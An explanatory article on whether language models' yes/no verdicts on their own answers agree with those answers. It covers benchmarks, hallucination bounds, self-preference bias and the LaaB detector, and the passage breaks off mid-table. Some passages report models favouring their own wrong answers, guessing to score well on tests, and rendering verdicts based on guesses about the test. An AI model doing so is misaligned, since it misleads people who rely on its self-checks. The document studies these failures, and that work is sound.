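# Logical consistency between a language model's answers and its verdicts on those answers

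## What does it mean for a model's answer and its verdict on that answer to agree?

A language model, a computer program that continues text, can answer a question and then, when given a second prompt, judge whether its answer is correct. The answer and the verdict agree if the model judges its answer correct. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia and then replies "No" when asked whether Canberra is correct, it has contradicted itself, and one of its two statements must be false. Researchers use this logic to look for errors in what models write, and some use it to train models.

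Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried an early version of the procedure in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had models answer an open question and then give the probability that the answer was true. Later work often asks for a bare "Yes" or "No". In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) first prompt a model to answer a question concisely. Their second prompt repeats the question and the answer, adds "Does the answer above reflect the facts?", and permits only "Yes" or "No". Nothing in that prompt identifies the answer as the model's own, and Kadavath and colleagues point out that their models had no way to tell text they had written from text someone else had supplied. They also stress that the second prompt poses a question about the world, since whether the answer is right does not depend on the model that wrote it.

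Here an *answer* is whatever the model produces in reply to a question or task, which some papers call a "response" or "generation". A *verdict* is the "Yes" or "No" that the same model then gives on that answer, which many papers call "self-judgment". *Ground truth* is correctness as determined by something outside the model, such as a reference answer or, for computer code, a test that runs the code. A *hallucination* is a plausible answer that is factually false. A verdict can be false in the same way, and Mi and colleagues call this evaluative hallucination.

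### The label rule

Three binary quantities describe an answer and its verdict. In the notation of Mi and colleagues, $L_r$ is 1 if the answer (the response) is correct and 0 otherwise. $O_j$ is the verdict (the judgment), either "Yes" or "No". $L_j$ is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise.

A "Yes" amounts to the claim that $L_r = 1$. That claim is true exactly when the answer is correct, so after a "Yes" the answer and the verdict are both right or both wrong, and $L_r = L_j$. A "No" amounts to the claim that $L_r = 0$. That claim is true exactly when the answer is wrong, so after a "No" one of the two is right and the other wrong, and $L_r = 1 - L_j$. There are only four possible cases, and the question about Australia's capital covers them all:

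| Answer | Verdict ($O_j$) | Answer correct? ($L_r$) | Verdict correct? ($L_j$) | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes | 1 | 1 | $L_r = L_j$ |
| Canberra | No | 1 | 0 | $L_r = 1 - L_j$ |
| Sydney | Yes | 0 | 0 | $L_r = L_j$ |
| Sydney | No | 0 | 1 | $L_r = 1 - L_j$ |

This relation is almost trivial as logic, but it is useful because an observer always sees the verdict and usually doesn't know whether the answer or the verdict is correct. Any two of these three quantities fix the third, so an estimate of whether the verdict is correct (a *meta-judgment*) also gives an estimate of whether the answer is correct. If the verdict is "No" and has an 80% chance of being right, the answer has a 20% chance of being right. Mi and colleagues base their hallucination detector, LaaB, on this conversion.

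The rule requires both labels to be strictly two-valued. An answer that names one author of a book correctly and another wrongly has no obvious $L_r$. The verdict also has to be forced into two values. Mi and colleagues concede that a model restricted to "Yes" or "No" might otherwise have said it did not know, and that the restriction may add noise. To label the answers, they first matched the text against reference answers, then used a model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another, and passed the unresolved cases to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. When 800 of these labels were checked by hand, the manual and automatic labels agreed about 96% of the time. If an answer's label is wrong, the verdict label that follows from it is wrong too, but the two still satisfy the rule, so satisfying the rule doesn't show that the labels are correct.

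### What a "No" proves and a "Yes" does not

Each "No" row of the table contains exactly one error, while the "Yes" rows contain either none or two. So when a model rejects its own answer, an observer can tell, without looking anything up, that the model has made a mistake. The observer cannot tell from the "No" alone whether the answer or the verdict is wrong, since the model may have rejected Sydney or Canberra. A "Yes" does not show whether the model has made a mistake, because it may have been right both times or wrong both times.

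Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, illustrates the double error with a multiplication. The model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 (it is 196), then puts the probability that this is correct at 0.86. Lu sorts answers into the same four cells as the table above, but uses "conflict" for cases where the verdict is wrong, because the model either rejects a correct answer or endorses a wrong one. The 197 example is therefore a conflict in Lu's sense, even though the model's verdict agrees with its answer.

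The same asymmetry holds for logical checks in general. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses such checks to find mistakes in decisions that people cannot verify, such as forecasts of events that have not happened yet. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, whatever the true chances are. If it gives a lower chance, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check does not show which. Both forecasts may still be badly off even if they are consistent.

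*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) quantifies what such a check misses, though it studies two models judging the same fixed claims rather than one model judging its own answers. The claims come in pairs of which exactly one is true, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself. A model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is just as wrong about the false claim, but it accepts one claim and rejects the other, as a correct model would, so the check doesn't catch it. In the paper's worked example, both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and in 6 of these both also accept the true one. The check confirms those 6 shared errors and misses the other 4. Training for consistency increases the share of errors the check misses, because a model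 that has learned to answer such pairs coherently rarely contradicts itself, and the check can't detect almost all the errors it still makes.

A "Yes" is still evidence that an answer is correct, though it isn't proof. Kadavath and colleagues found that accuracy went up when they kept only the answers that the model rated as more likely true than false. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and approves 63 of the correct answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Of the 81 answers it approves, 63 (78%) are correct, compared with 70% of all answers. Of the 19 it rejects, 7 (37%) are correct. Each "No" contradicts the model's answer, so either the answer or the verdict must be wrong. In this example, the answer is wrong in 12 cases and the verdict in 7. The "Yes" verdicts contradict nothing, so logic alone can't reveal the 36 errors among those cases, which are the 18 wrong answers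 and the 18 verdicts approving them.

### Probabilities, activations and training

Much of the research examines the probabilities behind a model's "Yes" or "No" as well as the word itself. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and then picks one, often with some randomness. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. For a verdict, researchers usually compare the total probability of "Yes" and its variants with that of "No" and its variants. This shows how strongly the model favors one verdict, which a single reply doesn't. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86 will still reply "No" about one time in seven if it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. Lu leaves out judgments with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 because they are too weak to count as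 a stance.

The model computes these probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for each token, called *internal activations*. A small classifier can learn to predict from these activations whether an answer is correct. Mi and colleagues train one such classifier to predict $L_r$ from signals produced while the model writes its answer, and another to predict $L_j$ from signals produced while it writes its verdict. We call these the *answer detector* and the *verdict detector*.

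*Fine-tuning* continues the training of a finished model on chosen examples, adjusting its parameters so that the desired output becomes more probable after each prompt. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that both methods normally score each output separately, whereas consistency is a relation between outputs. They propose adding a *consistency function*, which takes two or more prompts and the model's outputs and gives a high score when the outputs stand in the required relation. For an answer and its verdict, the crudest such function would give 0 after a "Yes" and −1 after a "No". They also warn that a model can score well on consistency with useless outputs, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never risks a contradiction.

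### Three things that go by the name of consistency

In the simplest sense, a model is consistent if it approves its own answers. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) call the model a *generator* when it produces answers and a *validator* when it judges them. Their opening example is ChatGPT in September 2023, which gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8 and then replied "False" to the statement that 7 + 8 = 15. Counting approvals is a flawed measure, because a validator that calls every answer correct gets a perfect score. In the invented example above, such a validator would raise the approval rate from 81% to 100% but lower the share of correct verdicts from 75% to 70%. Li and colleagues therefore randomise the test. On some tasks, they ask the generator for either a correct answer or a deliberately incorrect one, and the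 validator has to tell which it was given. On others, the validator has to pick the generator's answer out of two options in random order. A validator that always approves then scores only about 50%.

A different sense of consistency concerns predicted labels. The true labels always satisfy the label rule, because whether the answer is correct and what the verdict says about it together determine whether the verdict is correct, but predicted labels can violate the rule. Suppose the verdict is "Yes", the answer detector gives a 0.9 probability that the answer is correct, and the verdict detector gives a 0.3 probability that the verdict is correct. A "Yes" verdict is correct exactly when the answer is, so the two estimates contradict each other and at least one is wrong. This inconsistency is between two classifiers, and it can arise even when the model has approved its answer without hesitation.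 Mi and colleagues penalise such disagreements during training, though they note that the penalty does not guarantee agreement in every case.

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) requires the probability of an answer to rise and fall with the probability of approving it, across the whole range of candidate answers and not just the one the model gives. It measures how closely the log-odds of producing each candidate, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, correlate with the log-odds of replying "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether the candidate is correct. The paper's examples come from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. "Fruit" is the model's most likely next token after "Olives are a kind of", yet it replies "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It agrees that poodles are mammals, but gives "mammal" an unexpectedly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". A test that checked only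 the model's most likely answers would detect the inconsistency about olives but not the one about poodles.

Even in a faultless model, the probability of generating an answer can only track the probability of approving it so closely. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to name a noble gas. Seven elements qualify, and a good validator should approve each with a probability near 1. The generator has to divide a total probability of 1 among them, and is unlikely to produce oganesson as often as helium. Wording has the same effect, since "heart attack" is far more common than "myocardial infarction" and both can be right. The paper's definition of consistency allows for these differences by requiring that, when an agent's beliefs are fixed, its validator approves exactly the answers it believes valid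 and its generator produces only those, in any proportions. A low generator probability may only mean that few people use the phrase, so the raw scores need to be corrected for frequency before a mismatch counts as inconsistency.

None of these three senses requires the answer to be correct. A model could name Sydney as Australia's capital with high probability and approve that answer with high probability, while both detectors rate their targets as correct. It would be consistent in all three senses, but wrong, because the capital is Canberra. Consistency in another common sense, giving the same answer each time the same question is asked, doesn't require accuracy either. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled answers from OLMo 2, an open model, to multiple-choice questions about events after its release. They had selected these questions because OLMo 2 models failed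 them in open-ended form. On one set, the 32-billion-parameter version chose its most frequent option in about 79% of samples and was right 44% of the time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tested four main types of error detector, and all of them did much worse on mistakes that a model repeats across samples.

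## How often do answers and verdicts conflict, and why?

### The 2023 benchmark

In June 2023, Li and colleagues tested four models on six tasks and randomised the questions so that a validator couldn't score well by always approving. In the arithmetic task, a single prompt asks for one correct and one incorrect answer to a problem such as 89,541 − 9,374. If the model gives 80,167 as correct and 98,815 as incorrect, the validator has to reply "True" to 80,167 and "False" to 98,815. The trivia task asks for a correct and a misleading answer, such as "Walter" and "John" for Bruce Willis's real first name, and the validator has to pick the one the model gave as correct.

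In the equation task, the model changes one number so that an equation reaches a new total. For example, it can change the first 4 in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 to a 1 to get 52. The persona task gives a character an assignment that conflicts with their views, such as having a gun-control advocate write about the benefits of the Second Amendment, and the validator predicts which character wrote the text. The other two tasks involve rewriting a sentence in a given style and replying to harmful questions. The table gives the percentage of consistent pairs for three OpenAI models and Alpaca-30B, an open model.

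| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.7 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 53.9 |
| Equation | 66.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
| Persona | 79.6 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Trivia | 89.6 | 95.3 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
| Style | 92.6 | 94.3 | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Harmful questions | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| Average | 79.1 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 59.9 |

The OpenAI models have no score for harmful questions because they gave the same stock reply to every one. Without that task, Alpaca's average would be 61.5%. Guessing gives 50%, so GPT-4's 75.8% is about halfway between guessing and perfect consistency. Its scores on individual tasks range from 52% on personas to 95% on trivia.

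GPT-4 may have scored low on personas because it ignored the persona when writing or because it misjudged the text afterwards. The arithmetic test uses wrong answers that the model gave deliberately, which may be easier for it to recognise than mistakes it makes while trying to be right.

### Newer models

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on nine newer models. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme (an imperfect rhyme), and then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology. The paper reports double the share of cases in which a model contradicted itself, so that random guessing scores 1. Halving the scores gives contradiction rates of 32% for GPT-4o, about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet,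 4.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini. The average was 11%.

The tasks differ too much from those of 2023 for a direct comparison, but the two models with the lowest rates both reason at length before they reply. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) suggests why this might help. Models from the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families checked their own work unprompted in 73–96% of solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A separate round of self-verification was of some benefit to the older families but not to the newer ones. If a model has already checked an answer while writing it, there is less left to correct when it judges the answer later.

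On a harder test, the reasoning models did much worse. Mancoridis and colleagues took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and had it write five related questions for each. The model then answered these questions and graded its answers. It also graded answers it had made slightly wrong on purpose, so it couldn't do well by approving everything. The grade differed from the expected one in 33% of cases for o3-mini, 25% for DeepSeek-R1 and 18% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was far less consistent than o3-mini on the concept examples but more consistent here, so a model's rate of conflict depends on the task.

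In the *RankAlign* experiments, Rodriguez and colleagues measured the correlation between a model's scores when answering and when judging. For Gemma-2-2B before RankAlign training, it was 0.76 on category membership (is a bee an insect?) and 0.58 on choosing synonyms in context. Much of that agreement comes from both roles separating correct candidates from incorrect ones. Among correct candidates alone, the correlations fell to 0.55 and 0.33. Some of this shortfall may be harmless, since a valid answer can be worded in a rare way.

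### How accurate are bare verdicts?

Mi and colleagues used the bare "Yes" or "No" verdict as a hallucination detector and checked it against ground truth for four open models on four sets of factual questions. They report accuracy and *macro F1*, which is the average of the F1 scores for wrong and correct answers. The F1 score for wrong answers is high only if the detector catches most of them and flags few correct ones. A detector that never rejects an answer therefore gets a low macro F1, even when most answers are correct.

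The table shows averages across the four question sets. Its last column gives the accuracy the verdicts would have had if they were all "Yes", calculated from the share of correct answers in the full datasets.

| Model | Macro F1 of verdicts | Accuracy of verdicts | Accuracy of always "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2 | 64.6% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.1 | 78.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 69.4 | 74.9% | 66.5% |
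| Mistral-7B | 47.3 | 62.4% | 59.4% |

The verdicts were wrong in 22–38% of cases. For three of the models, they were only about three points more accurate than always saying "Yes" would have been. On NQ_Open, a set of real search queries, 67% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were correct, so always saying "Yes" would have been right 67% of the time, but only 59% of its verdicts were right. The verdicts still carry some information, because always saying "Yes" would give a macro F1 of only about 37 to 43. But Mistral's macro F1 of 47.3 is slightly below the roughly 49 that tossing a coin would give.

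### The two roles are learned separately

One reason for these errors is that ordinary text trains a model more to answer questions than to judge answers. A page that names Paris as the capital of France trains the model to produce "Paris", but few pages name a wrong capital and then reject it.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, controlled the training text to study how models answer questions and judge answers. They invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They fine-tuned eight open models on these sentences, without showing them any questions. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them, and at some points judged well above chance while answering almost nothing correctly. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability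 to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them faded more slowly.

Answers and verdicts conflicted most clearly after the researchers trained the models on an altered version of a fact. The models stopped producing the old answer but still judged it correct, along with the new one. The training sentences did not state that the old answer was now false. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, flagship models from OpenAI and Google in spring 2026, showed a weaker form of the same error with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American song chart. When judging which song held a given chart position, they were less likely to reject a song that had held it in a neighbouring week than another song from the top ten.

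Answering and judging are still related skills, though. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained only to solve them. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B did better on all six benchmarks with judging-only training than with solving-only training.

### Is judging easier than generating?

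A model's verdict can correct its answer if judging is easier than answering. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* that judging is easier, even for small models. They asked three sizes of FLAN-T5, an older Google model, to write a sentence using a given set of words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". People judged 27%, 42% and 39% of the sentences acceptable, from the smallest model to the largest. When the same models judged these sentences, they were right 54%, 60% and 66% of the time.

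Those figures are not directly comparable, because a yes-or-no question is easy to get right by luck. Since most of the sentences were bad, a judge that always said "No" would have been right 73%, 58% and 61% of the time. The smallest model did far worse than that baseline, and the others only slightly better. Better evidence comes from a test in which a FLAN-T5 model answered again whenever it had rejected its first answer. Accuracy rose on eight of twelve reasoning tasks and fell on three. On a logic puzzle with three objects, it rose from 50.7% to 57.2%.

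Guessing matters just as much with recent models. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models for past stock-market closing values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They also asked the models to judge the true value and an altered one. The values to judge came from the datasets, so the test compares answering with judging but doesn't measure how often a model contradicts its own answers. The raw gap looks large, with GPT 5.4 producing the right value 45% of the time and judging correctly 73% of the time.

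A simple correction for guessing assumes that a judge either knows the answer or guesses with even odds. If it knows the answer in a share $k$ of cases, its accuracy averaged over true and false candidates is $k + (1-k)/2$. Solving for $k$ gives the share of true candidates accepted plus the share of false candidates rejected, minus 1. The last column shows $k$ calculated from the published averages. It omits GPT 5.4 nano, which refused most of the harder questions and produced almost no correct values.

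| Model | Produces the right value | Accepts the true value | Rejects the altered value | Judging, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 34% |

After the correction, the average gap almost disappears. The coin-toss assumption is crude, though, and judging is still easier than answering in some cases. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of altered ones, for a corrected judging accuracy of 68%. The result also depends on how the false candidates are chosen, since "Banana" should be easier for any model to reject than "London" as the capital of France.

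### A lower bound on generated errors

Producing valid text is also, in a mathematical sense, at least as hard as recognising it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the rate at which a model generates errors cannot be much lower than twice its error rate on a particular task of classifying text as valid or invalid.

Take a finite set of plausible strings, divided into valid strings $V$ and errors $E$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains only valid strings. A *base model*, one that has only learned to imitate the training text, assigns each string $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$ and generates errors at the rate $\mathrm{err} = \hat p(E)$. In the classification task, half the test strings come from the training distribution and half are errors drawn uniformly from $E$. The classifier accepts a string if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$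 and rejects it otherwise. If it misclassifies a share $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ of the test strings ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"), then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

Here $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$, where $A$ is the set of accepted strings. The model is *calibrated* at this threshold if its output falls in $A$ as often as the training text does, and $\delta$ measures how far it is from that. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard training objective keeps $\delta$ small.

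The proof starts from the classifier's two possible mistakes, rejecting valid strings and accepting errors. Each kind of string makes up half the test, so $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} = p(V \setminus A) + |E \cap A|/|E|$. Every accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model generates accepted errors at a rate of at least $|E \cap A|/|E|$. The term $p(V \setminus A)$ is the share of training text outside $A$, and the share of the model's output outside $A$ differs from it by at most $\delta$. Each string outside $A$ has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so valid strings outside $A$ make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output. The rest of the output outside $A$ consists of errors, and adding these to the accepted errors gives the bound.

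The theorem takes the same form when questions are included, but counts the valid and wrong answers to each question. For example, suppose a model is asked for many people's birthdays, each with one right date and 364 wrong ones. It puts all its probability on the right date for 40% of the people and spreads it evenly over all 365 dates for the other 60%. For that 60%, every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies 60% of the true dates and none of the false ones, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 30%. The model is calibrated ($\delta = 0$), since 40% of its output and 40% of the training text lie above the threshold. The bound is $2 \times 0.30 - 1/364 \approx 59.7\%$, and the model's actual error rate is $0.6 \times 364/365 \approx 59.8\%$.

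A model that replied "I don't know" for the unknown birthdays would make no errors. The bound allows this because $\delta$ would rise to 0.6: all of the model's output would lie above the threshold, compared with 40% of the training text, which always states a date. The theorem therefore limits calibrated base models but doesn't make hallucination inevitable after further training. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, a related result puts the error rate at or above roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If that share is 20%, a base model should get at least about 20% of such facts wrong.

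The classifier in this theorem is a threshold that an analyst applies to the probabilities with which the model generates text, so the model never has to give a "Yes" or "No" verdict. The errors the classifier is tested on are also drawn at random, whereas a model judging its own answers faces errors it was inclined to make. The theorem's formula therefore can't be used with the error rate of the model's verdicts. For example, Mistral-7B's verdicts were wrong in about 38% of cases. Under the formula, that rate would imply that at least about 75% of its answers were wrong, but the actual figure was about 41%.

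### Models favour their own text

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a model to rate its own output more highly than it deserves. To measure it, researchers have to separate it from a general readiness to say "Yes". *Verification Mirage* (2026) did so with questions about medical images. It considered only wrong answers and used a statistical model to adjust for lenient judges and especially convincing errors. All six judges still accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. A judge that accepted 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 50% of its own at the lowest ratio and 79% at the highest.

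*When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that judges are also biased towards accepting wrong solutions from other models in their own family, and that the bias is weaker when the judge's own solutions look different from those it is judging. This suggests that the bias arises because the models make similar mistakes, and that a judge doesn't need to recognise its own text to show it. Similarly, a person who makes a mistake in a calculation is likely to find the same mistake plausible when checking it.

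A model may also be right to prefer its own answer, since that answer may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore reran four earlier self-preference experiments and added a baseline for the quality of the judge's evaluations. Some reruns used maths, code and multiple-choice questions, where the researchers could check which answer was right.

Self-preference makes contradictions rarer, because a biased judge rejects fewer of its own mistakes. A low rate of conflict can therefore be a sign of bias as well as accuracy. More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce the general tendency to answer "Yes". When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 mini from low to medium, the share of true statements it accepted rose from 71% to 91%, but the share of false ones it rejected fell from 54% to 43%.

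### A forced "Yes" or "No" hides uncertainty

Some conflicts arise even when the model's beliefs are coherent. Suppose a model gives Sydney a 40% chance of being the right answer to a question and gives every alternative a lower chance. Sydney is its best guess, but if it is then asked whether Sydney is correct, "No" is the better reply, because Sydney is more likely wrong than right.

Such guesses are common because tests reward them. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses therefore scores higher on those nine than an equally knowledgeable model that says when it doesn't know.

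Davidson and colleagues found that models that decline to answer a question will still judge answers to it. GPT 5.4 nano refused most requests for lottery numbers and other thinly covered facts, but no model refused to give a verdict on them. When asked to judge lottery numbers from two decades earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had no access to the records. In one reply it accepted the numbers, on the grounds that statements in such prompts usually come from real data. In another it judged them probably made up, on the grounds that hallucination tests often use invented numbers. Both replies count as verdicts, although they rest on guesses about the test rather than knowledge of the draw.

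## How is the logical rule turned into a training signal?

The label rule only separates possible combinations of labels from impossible ones. Training needs a graded score for how far a set of outputs is from satisfying the rule, so that small changes to the parameters can improve the score.

In the general form that Pres and colleagues give, a model with parameters $\theta$ produces an output $y_i$ for each of $n$ related prompts, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and training tries to raise the average score of their consistency function $\phi$:

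$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1),\, \dots,\, y_n \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_n)}\big[\phi(x_1, \dots, x_n, y_1, \dots, y_n)\big].$$

For an answer and its verdict, $n$ is 2. The crude function gives 0 after a "Yes" and −1 after a "No", so its average is minus the fraction of answers that the model rejects. A model that always said "Yes" would get a perfect score, so training also has to keep an ordinary objective $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, such as the likelihood of good example outputs. Pres and colleagues describe three ways to combine this objective with the average.

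### Hard constraint, penalty or projection

Suppose someone repeatedly asks a model for Australia's capital. In 50% of runs it names Canberra and approves the answer, and in 10% it names Canberra and rejects it. In 20% it names Sydney and approves it, and in 20% it names Sydney and rejects it. The average score is −0.3.

A hard constraint would allow only parameters that never lead the model to reject its own answer. Training moves parameters in small steps and can't easily enforce an all-or-nothing condition, so developers usually impose hard constraints when the model is in use. They discard each run that breaks the rule and sample again. In the example, Canberra is then the answer in 50 of the remaining 70 runs, or 71%, up from 60%. The FLAN-T5 test in which the model answered again after rejecting its first answer was one round of this procedure.

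A weighted penalty, or soft constraint, adds the average score to the ordinary objective:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi].$$

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much performance on the ordinary objective can be traded for consistency during training. Developers can optimise for consistency with reinforcement learning, using $\phi$ as the reward, so that each "No" lowers the reward by one point.

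Projection, which statisticians call posterior regularisation, looks for the distribution $q$ that satisfies the rule and is closest to the model's present distribution, then moves the model towards it. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum q \ln (q/p)$, and training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \min_{q}\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

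(The paper prints a plus sign, which would reward distance from consistency.) In the example, the closest consistent distribution leaves out the rejected runs and scales up the others, which gives Canberra the same 71% as resampling. Its distance from the model is $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$. In practice, developers approximate the projection by sampling outputs, keeping the consistent ones and fine-tuning the model on them. Fine-tuning changes the model once and avoids the extra computation that resampling needs at every use.

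Canberra's share of the answers rises in this example only because the model approves it 83% of the time, compared with 50% for Sydney. If the model approved both equally often, discarding the rejected runs would not change their shares. If it approved Sydney more often, the procedure would make its answers worse.

### What LaaB's detectors read

LaaB, the hallucination detector of Mi and colleagues, uses a weighted penalty to train two small classifiers. The language model produces the answers, verdicts and activations, but its parameters don't change. LaaB can therefore flag false answers but can't reduce how many the model gives.

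For each model, Mi and colleagues collected answers and verdicts on four question sets and used 70% of them for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They needed to check only the answers against ground truth, because the label rule then determined the verdict labels.

Each version of LaaB extracts one of three kinds of signal from both the answer and the verdict. The simplest is the hidden state, meaning the activations at a single layer for the last token of the text. That token comes after all the others, so its activations can summarise the whole answer. Mi and colleagues tried eight evenly spaced layers and kept the one that worked best on the validation data, choosing separately for answers and verdicts.

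Another signal comes from the logit lens. A model normally multiplies the activations of its last layer by an output matrix to get its token probabilities. Applying the same matrix to an earlier layer gives a rough idea of what the model would have written if it had stopped there. LaaB records the probability of each answer token at every layer, which shows whether the wording became likely in early or late layers. A small network then condenses these probabilities into a single list of numbers for the whole answer.

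For each verdict, LaaB adds up the probabilities of "Yes" and equivalents such as "True" and "Correct" at each layer, and does the same for "No". It keeps the total for the verdict the model gave, and that total minus the other. If the model replied "Yes" and a layer gives 0.8 to the "Yes" words and 0.1 to the "No" words, the detector receives 0.8 and 0.7 for that layer.

The last kind of signal is attention. When a model processes a token, each of its *attention heads* spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. These weights determine how much information the head draws from each token. LaaB measures how a head divides its attention among the parts of the text. For an answer, these parts are the instruction, the question, the marker that introduces the answer, and the answer's own earlier words. For a verdict, the six parts include the question, the answer being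 judged, and the request for "Yes" or "No". An answer might be more likely to be false if the model gave little attention to the question while writing it.

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and the 70-billion-parameter version has 5,120. Most of these heads behave almost the same way whether an answer is true or false. Mi and colleagues ranked the heads by how much their attention differed between true and false answers, then kept the top heads that together accounted for 85% of the total difference.

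In the hidden-state version, each detector has about 1.1 million parameters, compared with 7 to 70 billion in the models they monitor. The answer detector outputs a probability $a$ that the answer is false, and the verdict detector outputs a probability $b$ that the verdict is false. Both learn mainly from *cross-entropy*, the standard loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true label.

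### The logic loss

To compare the meta-judgment with the answer detector's output, LaaB uses the label rule to convert it into a probability that the answer is false, which is $b$ after a "Yes" and $1 - b$ after a "No". The logic loss penalises the gap $d$ between $a$ and this implied probability. It uses the *Huber loss*, which is quadratic for small gaps and linear for large ones. With the threshold of 0.5 that Mi and colleagues chose, it is

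$$H(d) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2} d^2 & \text{if } |d| \le 0.5, \\ 0.5\,(|d| - 0.25) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The linear part keeps a few extreme disagreements, which may come from noisy data, from dominating the training.

Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital and then replies "Yes" when asked whether that was correct. The answer and the verdict are both false, so $L_r = L_j = 0$. The answer detector gives only a 0.3 probability that the answer is false, while the verdict detector gives a 0.8 probability that the verdict is false. The gap is 0.5, exactly at the threshold, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5^2 = 0.125$.

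This loss alone would pull the two scores towards each other equally, although the verdict detector is much closer to the truth. Mi and colleagues therefore multiply it by a different weight for each detector. If $c_r$ and $c_j$ are the probabilities that the answer detector and the verdict detector give to the true labels, the weights are

$$w_r = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{c_j}{c_r}\right), \qquad w_j = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{c_r}{c_j}\right).$$

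In this case $c_r = 0.3$ and $c_j = 0.8$. The answer detector gets a weight of $\ln(1 + 0.8/0.3) \approx 1.30$ and the verdict detector a weight of $\ln(1 + 0.3/0.8) \approx 0.32$, so the less confident detector's weight is about four times as large. If the detectors were equally confident in the true labels, both weights would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

The table repeats the calculation for a model that names Sydney and then replies "No". The answer is still false, but the verdict is now true.

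| Verdict | $a$: answer false | $b$: verdict false | Implied chance that the answer is false | Logic loss | Weight for answer detector | Weight for verdict detector |
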